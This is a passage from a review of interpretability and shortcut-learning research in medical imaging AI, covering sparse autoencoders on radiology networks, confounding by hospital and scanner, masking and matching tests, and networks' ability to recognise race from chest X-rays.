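Since then, many researchers have moved from GANs to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time and can build a detailed picture from pure noise. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a diffusion model can also be the classifier. The model reconstructs the image once under each possible label and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. The reconstruction under the other label serves as a counterfactual image. In the examples, a melanoma changed colour and became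 less intense, and the signs of fluid around the lungs shrank on a chest X-ray. This largely answers the objection about one opaque model explaining another, since there is only one model. But the method cannot explain an existing classifier of a different kind, and both examples show changes a doctor would expect.

Other work has tried to make the edits more precise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept in each counterfactual image and making a set of them for each picture that together reveal every feature the classifier relies on. With chest X-rays, an editor asked to add a disease may also add the tubes and wires that usually accompany it. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a chest X-ray editor for finding shortcuts, describes an earlier system that deals with this by confining changes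 to an area marked by hand. It criticises the evaluation of another system, which checked only whether the edits changed a classifier's score, because a radiologist might not see the intended disease in the edited picture.

*CPathOGen* (2026) uses an edited tissue image to probe a classifier only if the requested change can be measured in the image itself. This rules out images in which the generator was supposed to enlarge the nuclei but didn't. If the generator enlarged the nuclei and also altered the stain, the check will catch the second change only if someone thinks to measure the stain.

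## Can the network's internal signals be separated into nameable features?

Most counterfactual images depend on a generator that can draw the feature in question, but researchers can avoid this by looking directly at the activity inside the network. For each image, a layer near the end of a medical network typically produces a list of 500 to 4,000 numbers, and each position in the list is called a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as a pacemaker or a wide heart, researchers could name them one by one and check which ones predict disease.

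### Why one neuron responds to several things

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) give the usual explanation in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. A network seems to represent each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, and it uses many more directions than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. The directions must overlap, but this causes little confusion if each image contains only a few of the features.

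Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features. It could use the direction (1, 0) for a wide heart, (0, 1) for fluid around the lungs and (0.6, 0.8) for a pacemaker. The first neuron then responds to both wide hearts and pacemakers, and the second to both fluid and pacemakers. The films that most activate the first neuron would therefore be a puzzling mixture. No neuron responds only to pacemakers, although pacemakers have their own direction.

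This account may not hold for every medical network. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) tested part of it in *MedSAE*, using MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They pasted two X-rays into opposite corners of a blank image and checked whether the network's activity was a weighted sum of its activity for each X-ray alone. Over 100,000 pairs, the best weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real activity, with an average similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The weights averaged 0.49 but varied a lot from pair to pair. The test also combined two separate X-rays, so it doesn't establish that activity adds up the same way for two diseases in one chest.

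### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to recover the hidden directions. Researchers train it without labels after the first network is finished. It learns a long list of items, often called a dictionary, and rewrites the activity for each image as a sum of a few of them. Let h be the n neuron values for one image, and let m be the number of items in the dictionary, usually several times n.

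1. Encode the activity. Multiply h by a grid of weights W, add a constant b to each result, and replace negative values with zero: z = ReLU(Wh + b). Each of the m numbers in z is the strength of one item.
2. Keep few active items. Many versions set all but the K largest strengths to zero. Others rely on the penalty in step 4.
3. Decode. Add up the directions of the active items, each multiplied by its strength: ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one item's direction, and c is another constant.
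4. Penalise errors and excess. The training program adjusts W, b, D and c to lower L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ over all the images. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the other is the total strength of the active items, with λ setting how much that matters.

The columns of D are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise the program could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

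In the two-neuron example, a film that shows only a pacemaker produces h = (0.6, 0.8). If the rows of W are the three directions and the constants are zero, the encoder gives strengths of 0.6 for the wide heart, 0.8 for fluid and 1 for the pacemaker. If we keep only the largest strength, the pacemaker's, decoding gives exactly (0.6, 0.8). A wide heart at 0.6 plus fluid at 0.8 would also reconstruct the activity perfectly, so we can't tell which explanation is right from reconstruction alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the pacemaker and 0.14 for the pair.

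The penalty has the side effect of teaching the autoencoder to understate every strength. For example, lowering the pacemaker's strength to 0.95 adds 0.0025 of error but reduces the sum of the error and the penalty to 0.0975. Abdulaal and colleagues reduce this effect by having one part of the encoder determine which items are present and another estimate how strong they are. Penalizing the number of active items would avoid the problem, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) states the goal in that form. But a count changes in whole-number jumps, so the training program has no gradient to follow.

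The method can also fail in the toy example. A patient with a moderately wide heart and some fluid, but no pacemaker, could produce the same activity of (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder would activate its pacemaker feature. The method works only if such combinations are rare, but many are common in medicine. Heart failure, for example, both enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

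### What the method has found in medical networks

Abdulaal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to write chest X-ray reports. The autoencoder learned a dictionary of 49,152 features from the activity of Rad-DINO, a network trained on medical images, on 239,931 X-rays. A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, based on the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activated it most strongly. Given a new X-ray, the program lists the descriptions of the active features, and a language model turns the list into a report.

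On 3,403 test films, these reports scored 34.3 out of 100 for agreement with the radiologists on 14 common findings. CheXagent, an existing report-writing model, scored 22.5, and copying the report of the most similar training film scored 25.5. Microsoft's MAIRA-2, a much larger system trained specifically to write reports, scored 41.6. A radiologist who checked 165 sentences from 30 reports found about half the rate of clinically significant errors in the new system's reports, but the sample was small and only one person checked it. Abdulaal and colleagues also trained an image generator to draw films from the network's activity. When they raised or lowered the item for a pacemaker, a pacemaker appeared or vanished, and changing an item for an enlarged heart had a similar effect.

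In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to learn 16,384 features from the middle of MAIRA-2's language component. Some features concerned the patient, such as the placement or removal of chest tubes, and others concerned the writing, such as the use of "however" before a possible problem.

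To test what the items do, they added an item's direction to the network's activity and compared the new report with the old one. The best item by this measure changed only 11.3% of reports in the intended way and no other. Across all items, about 35% of reports did not change, and unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. One item seemed to stand for notifying a doctor of a finding by telephone, but strengthening it made the model report air around one lung and fluid around the other. An item's name can therefore accurately describe when the item is active and still be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

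In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started from a classifier for chest diseases, reasoning that its internal features would be more relevant to diagnosis than those of a general network. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the activity at a different point from the one they take as input. A hundred transcoders with 15,000 features each gave 1.5 million candidates, which the team cut to about 5,000 (or to between 500 and 1,000, according to another passage of the paper). The input included the radiologist's report as well as the X-ray, and the report included the section that supplied the labels. Some of the features may therefore respond to words in the report, which would make them poor candidates for new visual signs. The team had not yet named the features or shown them to radiologists.

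In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activity of two networks for 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. One network, BiomedParse, was built for medical images, and the other, DINOv3, for images in general. With only ten features, they kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC for recognising anatomy, which fell from 0.907 with the full activity to about 0.80. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the ten features kept about 73% of the improvement over guessing. This is still impressive compression, but the scans excluded disease, and recognising which organs appear in a slice is much easier than predicting who will fall ill.

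Other medical uses are mostly audits. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines why a medical model sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords the question, using a dictionary that other researchers had learned from the general language model it was built on. Renzulli and colleagues mention earlier work that exposed biases in the data behind a melanoma classifier, and other work that found dictionary items for particular cell types in tissue images.

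### Where the names come from

A dictionary item is only a direction, so researchers have to name it. They collect examples that activate it strongly and others that don't, and ask a language model what distinguishes them. To test the name, they usually give a model new examples in random order and ask it to pick out those that fit. Guessing would be right half the time. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a quicker method, matching each item to the nearest word in a large fixed vocabulary. Renzulli and colleagues decided against this because a good medical vocabulary is hard to build.

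| Work | What the naming model saw | How well the names did |
|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 21 distinct names for items scored above 70% accuracy, against 2 for MedCLIP's raw neurons |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Text only | 1.8% of all items scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 46% scored below 0.5 |
| Wesp and colleagues | Scan slices, with the body part, type of scan and patient's details | A model chose the right name from five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 items and 70 of 100 BiomedParse items |
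| Holland and colleagues | Radiology reports | 52.5% of the imaging items that predicted disease reached 75% accuracy |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Bouzid and colleagues tried to name nearly every item, while Wesp and colleagues picked the 100 most coherent for each network. The dictionary's advantage over raw neurons is also smaller than it looks, because the dictionary had 16 times as many items as MedCLIP had neurons, and so many more chances of a good match.

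The 21 names from Renzulli and colleagues all describe things a radiologist would expect to see, such as fluid around the right lung or an enlarged heart with congested vessels. Many combine two findings, or a finding and a device, as in "Diffuse bilateral pulmonary infiltrates with central line placement". The autoencoder may have been unable to separate features that usually occur together, or the naming model may tend to describe everything in the picture.

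The words used to name features come from radiology reports or from a model that learned from medical text, so the procedure favours what medicine already knows. A feature that radiologists never mention can show up in their reports only through the findings that tend to occur with it. If it is more common in older patients, for instance, a model that reads reports may name it after arthritis of the spine. When Abdulaal and colleagues doubled the size of their dictionary, the generated reports became slightly less accurate. They suggest that the finer features were harder to describe because the radiologists' reports lacked the detail.

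Curation narrows the set of patterns further. Tang and colleagues gave priority to patterns that matched the five diagnoses they wanted to explain. This is sensible for explaining a diagnosis, but it discards the patterns that someone looking for unknown signs would want to keep. A low score on the naming test also doesn't show why a pattern failed. Some of the failed patterns are probably noise, some blend several features, and a few may be real properties of the body that nobody has named.

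### A predictive feature that no term fits

The kind of marker Vedaldi imagined would appear here as an item that predicts disease in new patients and that no existing term describes. Of these groups, only Holland and colleagues followed up such items, in their study of abdominal CT scans. Two of the items they followed up turned out very differently.

Feature I76 predicted later sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), pneumonia and wasting. The language model could not find a name for it in the reports, but radiologists who looked at the scans that activated it most saw loops of bowel that were severely swollen and full of fluid. Doctors know this sign well, and earlier research had linked blocked bowels to bacteria escaping from the gut. The sign was missing only from the reports, so a failure of automatic naming is weak evidence that a feature is new to medicine.

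I87 has remained unexplained for longer. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses that Holland and colleagues examined, more than any other item. Of those 96 associations, 91 were replicated in further patients at the same hospital, 93 at a community hospital, and 73 at the Mayo Clinic in other states. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other characteristics, and for up to ten related items, 52 remained. To locate the feature, they blanked out small cubes of 15 scans and measured how far its strength fell. The falls were concentrated in the liver, the spleen, the first part of the small intestine, and the veins that carry blood from the spleen and gut to the liver.

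I87 is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, and somewhat more common in those with a scarred liver or a liver transplant. These conditions and several others, even combined, did not account for all its associations. Holland and colleagues therefore say it may be a "previously unrecognized imaging phenotype", meaning a visible pattern in the body that nobody has described. They label it only as an uncharacterised pattern of the liver and bile ducts.

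I87 may simply be a summary of how ill a patient looks. Merlin, the network Holland and colleagues took apart, was trained partly on patients' diagnosis codes, and such a summary would have helped it predict them. I87 predicts two-thirds of all the diagnoses tested, across every group of diseases, which fits this explanation fairly well. Adjusting for other measurements should have removed some of the effect of general illness, but only as far as those measurements captured it. Holland and colleagues also treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent, which makes the associations look more certain than they are. I87 is still a serious candidate, and the best example so far of what the method might find.

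### Would another training run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the items in one autoencoder's dictionary with those in another's and counted a pair as shared if the two items pointed in nearly the same direction. The share was 42% for a small language model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of 131,000 items. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the items in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

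The unshared items were harder to describe on average, but many had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the network uses.

It is unclear how far this applies to medical images. Smaller dictionaries matched each other more often, which should help, because most medical dictionaries are smaller than Llama's. But longer training also improved the match, and the small language model's autoencoders were trained on 8 billion pieces of text, while Holland and colleagues trained theirs on 15,331 scans. Their dictionary also keeps only the K strongest items, and dictionaries of that type were less stable than those that use the penalty on total strength.

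This instability undermines claims about the network itself, such as how many features it has or whether it represents I87 as a single feature. It does less damage to discovery. If an item predicts heart attacks in patients from three other hospitals, its absence from the next dictionary doesn't make the prediction false. A pattern that recurred in most of a hundred runs would be a better candidate for expensive follow-up than one that appeared once, and an ensemble like the one Tang and colleagues built could be used to count how often each pattern recurs.

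A more basic worry is that autoencoders might produce sensible-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. Images with a similar layout of light and dark cause similar activity even when the weights are random, so a feature could respond to all the slices through the pelvis even in an untrained network. The randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues used on heatmaps can check for this.

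Wesp and colleagues ran such a test on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. In some settings, the autoencoder reproduced over 90% of the variation in the random network's activity, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful. The resulting features were much less useful for recognising anatomy, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65. Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently the images that activated a feature most strongly showed the same few organs. The random network scored at most 0.20, while DINOv3 scored between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the settings. BiomedParse ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so with poorly chosen settings the trained medical network did no better than the untrained one. Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of the naming test because they considered it to have no meaningful structure. Including it would have shown how many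 convincing names an untrained network receives, and therefore how far the other names can be trusted.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in direct comparisons with simpler methods. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the main results, all from language models. Across 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used dictionary items did no better than one that used the raw activity. Asking a model to write about a chosen subject worked better than strengthening the matching dictionary item. After such results, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

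Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or act on it. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering which concepts matter. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines can find the features that predict clicks and read their names. When methods were compared on this question, hypotheses from sparse autoencoders held up more often than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful. Bouzid and colleagues' poor results with steering MAIRA-2 fit this argument, since steering means acting on a concept that is already known.

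The argument is sound, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have specified the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. For example, someone may understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. I76 is a discovery in this sense, because swollen bowels were familiar but the language model could not find them in the reports. A sign that medicine has never described is harder to find.

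The difference matters because of how Peng and colleagues answer the criticism that autoencoders are unreliable. They point out that once an item has a name, people can label the concept in the data themselves and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder, so a faulty item does no lasting harm. A radiologist could already grade bowel swelling on a fresh set of scans, but nobody can do the same for I87 until someone works out what to look for. For now, the only way to measure I87 is to run Merlin and the dictionary on each new scan. Holland and colleagues have released the trained dictionary so that other hospitals can do this, but every result will depend on the same two networks.

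## Is the network reading the disease or the circumstances of the scan?

Before looking for a biological explanation of a feature like I87, researchers have to rule out the possibility that it reflects the circumstances of the scan rather than the patient's body.

An X-ray records many of these circumstances. Hospitals use different machines and image-processing software. Technicians put a metal marker in the corner of the film to show left or right, and its style varies between hospitals. With a portable machine, they usually take the film from the front instead of from behind, which makes the heart look larger. Patients already treated may have tubes or wires in the chest. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists similar traces in other kinds of image, including the make of an MRI scanner and surgical markings on the skin around a lesion.

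Researchers call such a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but would fail elsewhere. Shortcuts usually arise from confounding, in which another factor is related to both the image and the label. For example, severely ill patients are more likely to have a portable film and more likely to have pneumonia, so pneumonia is more common in portable films. Confounding of this kind is probably why darker films raised the abnormality score in the StylEx study.

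### A high score from the hospital alone

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays. The first treats seriously ill patients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with only 10 of the second hospital's. If a network learns only to tell the hospitals apart, it gives every X-ray from the first a pneumonia score of 0.3 and every X-ray from the second a score of 0.01.

The 310 films with pneumonia and 1,690 without make 523,900 pairs of a sick and a well patient. In 300 × 990 = 297,000 of these pairs, the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the well patient from the second, so the sick patient has the higher score. In another 219,900, both patients come from the same hospital and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. The network ranks the other 7,000 pairs wrongly. The AUC is therefore (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or about 0.78.

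The scores are also accurate as probabilities, since 30% of the films that score 0.3 show pneumonia. But within either hospital the AUC is 0.5, because every film there gets the same score.

Something close to this happened in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 real films. It included films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labeled "pneumonia", and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, where 1.2% were. Ranking the test films by hospital alone, without looking at them, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues then trained a network on films from both places and tested it on new patients.

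| Test films | Network's AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training films | 0.815 |

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a failure in Indiana. But the network did at least as well there as it did within either of its own hospitals. It had lost only the advantage of knowing which hospital a film came from. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia.)

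To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. A network trained with a rate of 5% at both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. A network trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH reached 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The second network was therefore probably worse at recognising pneumonia, even though it scored much higher in the usual test, which uses new patients from the same hospitals.

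Hiding the corner markers would not have solved the problem. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The differences between the hospitals' films probably came from the machines and the way each hospital processed and compressed its images.

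Using scans from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored as negatives, with air in white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

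### Testing at another hospital

Many early COVID-19 classifiers had an extreme version of the two-hospital problem. They learned from positive films from one source and negative films from another, so anything that distinguished the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated these classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They used 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and negative films from the NIH.

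The networks did very well on new films from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did much worse on films from the original sources, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

A drop like this can occur without shortcuts if the label means something different at the new hospital. Some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but may have had no visible signs of the disease on their films. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler networks.

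They also tested particular cues directly. Because heatmaps often highlighted the left-right markers, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. This raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative film by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive films, also raised the score sharply. Generated images suggested that the networks also used haze in the lungs, a real sign of the disease.

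External validation means testing a network on data from places that supplied none of the original data. It is good at exposing cues peculiar to the original hospitals, such as the style of a marker, but it cannot expose a cue that accompanies the disease everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the film was taken from the front or from behind, at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, recognising sex will help predict the disease in both. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, even though half of that performance persisted at the new hospitals.

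Treatment is the clearest example of a cue that carries over from one hospital to another. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows on later films. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, a network that mainly detects drains could repeatedly pass external validation. But as Zech and colleagues point out, it could miss the disease in an emergency department, where patients do not have drains yet.

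A radiologist would recognise a drain at once and not mistake it for a new sign of disease, but a fainter trace of treatment, or of a week in bed, would be much easier to mistake for one.

### Comparing matched patients

Another check is to compare sick and well patients whose circumstances were alike. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. They first found that a network could predict each of 19 other facts from the image better than chance. It identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted, with an AUC of 0.79, whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority.

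Their fracture network reached an AUC of 0.78. To find out what this depended on, they kept the network the same and paired each fracture film in the test set with a similar film without a fracture, matching on more and more facts.

| How the researchers chose the films without fractures | Network's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
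| Matched also on scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

By the last row the network did no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about broken bones. Matching on age and sex alone, which is common in medical research, would not have revealed this. The hospital details could predict fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, perhaps because doctors send patients with suspected fractures through the hospital differently from patients with chronic aches.

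However, the network was weak. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained only its final step, using shrunken images and only 572 fracture films. They also retested a better network, which Gale and colleagues in Australia had trained on about twice as many films, at higher resolution and cropped to the hip joint. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Australian data had fewer recorded variables to match on, but a network that depended on age or the scanner would probably not have reached 0.99 even before matching. A network therefore doesn't have to rely on shortcuts when the sign is clear and the network is able to detect it.

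Matching removes the influence of the facts that researchers match on, provided the records are accurate, but not of facts that nobody recorded. It can also hide a real sign. Suppose a network had learned to detect a bone texture that precedes fractures and is most common in old, thin people. Matching on age and weight would remove much of the difference between the groups, and the AUC would fall even though the texture was a real sign. A visible crack in the bone would still clearly distinguish the groups after matching, but a subtle new sign might not. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about training a network to ignore the hospital or scanner. Because the hospital and scanner also vary with disease severity and which patients get referred, the training may remove a shortcut, useful medical information, or both.

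### Blacking out the lungs

If a network can still detect lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained one set of networks on whole films, a second on films with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and a third on films with a black rectangle over the whole lung area, which also hid most of the heart. They trained a fourth set on only the lungs and a fifth on only the area inside the rectangle.

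Even with the rectangle in place, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting information beyond these facts from the edges of the film. A radiology resident shown a sample of films with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 abnormalities present. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible with the lungs covered.

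These networks were trained on images without lungs, so their success shows that the edges of the film contain enough information to predict the label, but not that an ordinary network uses it. To test that, Sourget and colleagues took the networks trained on whole films and tested them on covered ones. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. This result is more worrying, although the networks may have done badly on the lungs alone partly because a pair of lungs on a black background looks unlike the films they were trained on.

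Masking also assumes that researchers know where the disease should appear, and those searching for unknown signs can't assume that. If a network detected lung disease from the shoulders, it might be detecting muscle wasting caused by the disease. The PadChest results don't look like a real effect on the body, which should have carried over better to films from the NIH. The networks trained with the rectangle had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on those films, although the networks trained on whole films also did badly, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.72.

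The test cannot detect a shortcut inside the visible area. Sourget and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of the retina and glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it partly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks given only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while those given everything except the disc reached 0.58, as one would hope. But when the researchers left a slightly larger circle visible around the disc in the glaucoma photographs only, the disc-only networks' AUC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the apparent size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A heatmap would not have revealed this shortcut, because it would have highlighted the correct part of the eye.

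### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

In all these studies the label was a disease that can show on the film, so it was hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from reading the disease. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling avoided this problem by choosing labels that no one would expect to show in a bone. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans, and whether they avoided beer, as Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee arthritis. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts their number at more than 25,000.

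The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Hill and colleagues attributed these results to confounders, such as differences in equipment and markers between the clinics where people had their X-rays, rather than to chance or "a hidden truth about beans or beer". If people at one clinic eat refried beans more often than people at another, a network that recognises the clinic can predict who eats them, just as the network in the pneumonia example predicted disease from the hospital.

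The researchers tried to remove these cues, with little success. Hill said that when they stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not previously used. A network could also predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. ZME Science reports that the patterns remained after extensive processing meant to make the images more uniform. The networks also came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious.

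An AUC of 0.73 is respectable for this field, close to what Poplin and colleagues reached for heart attacks and strokes and Lu and colleagues for death within twelve years. If Hill's label had been early kidney disease, the same AUC and heatmaps might have been published as evidence that kidney disease leaves traces in the knee, and someone would probably have suggested a plausible mechanism involving calcium. People reject the beer result because they already know it is absurd, but they would have no such knowledge about a disease nobody fully understands.

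The experiment does not show that the retinal or mortality results are spurious. Poplin and colleagues' prediction of sex, for instance, worked in two very different populations. Even a knee X-ray could contain some information about beer drinking. If a network can recognise sex from the knee, and men drink more beer, the prediction would probably work at other hospitals, but it would still be wrong to conclude that beer changes the knee. Hill concluded that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use networks to discover new medical patterns.

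### Do newer models still take shortcuts?

So far there is little sign that size alone stops models from relying on the habits of a particular hospital, although larger models trained on more varied data might be expected to do so less. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. It found that one of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

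*RoentMod* tested several chest X-ray models by adding one disease to a film and checking whether the scores for other diseases changed. They did in every model, including two large general-purpose ones, Ark+ and ELIXR-B. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised Ark+'s scores for all the other findings. Some of these changes may come from the editing itself. Both large models tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited films whatever disease had been added, possibly because the edits left a haze that looks like fluid.

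The evidence on MedCLIP, the model whose neurons Renzulli and colleagues tried to name, is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its final internal features and found an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier network. But some drain labels were wrong, which could have hidden part of the difference. Three of five films they inspected had a drain despite the label "no drain".

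Pedersen and colleagues also trained classifiers on 16 earlier stages of MedCLIP to see where its confidence rose. In previous experiments with artificial shortcuts, small objects affected the later layers, and noise across the whole image affected the earlier ones. Confidence about pneumothorax rose late, which they interpret as a sign that the model uses drains. But a pneumothorax is also confined to one part of the image, so a model that detected the disease properly might show the same pattern.

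A model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information to recognise disease. It might even use information about the scanner to correct for differences in brightness. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a test by Zhang on UNI, a large model for microscope images of tissue. Removing most of the information about the hospital from UNI's internal features reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of UNI's success at recognising disease did not depend on information about the hospital.

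Other researchers look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. A cue can serve as a shortcut only if it is related to the label and a network can detect it in the image, and both can be measured in advance. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a program that estimates how much risk each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the type of scan, poses. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with the FDA, the American medicines regulator, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). G-AUDIT found subtle biases that people often overlook in a collection of skin photographs. But it can assess only recorded attributes, so it would have missed the emergency department's inverted films unless someone had written down how each department stored its images.

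## How do networks recognise race in chest X-rays, and why is it hard to say?

Networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it, and this is one of the most accurate predictions anyone has made from such images. Tests for shortcuts work best when researchers have a particular cue in mind, such as a chest drain or a hospital's marker, but for race, they still don't know which cue to test.

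Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can recognise race in chest X-rays in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They used three American collections, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, each with more than 200,000 films. The label was each patient's self-reported race: Asian, Black or White. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded in different ways, and groups too small to analyse.

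On new patients from the same collection, the AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the collection and the type of network. On the other two collections it was 0.96 to 0.98. For Asian patients it fell as low as 0.91. The pneumonia networks that had learned to recognise hospitals did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere, so a cue peculiar to one hospital is unlikely to explain these results. Networks also recognised race from chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96, and from mammograms, with 0.81. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on films from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest this lower figure may be due to how that network was trained.

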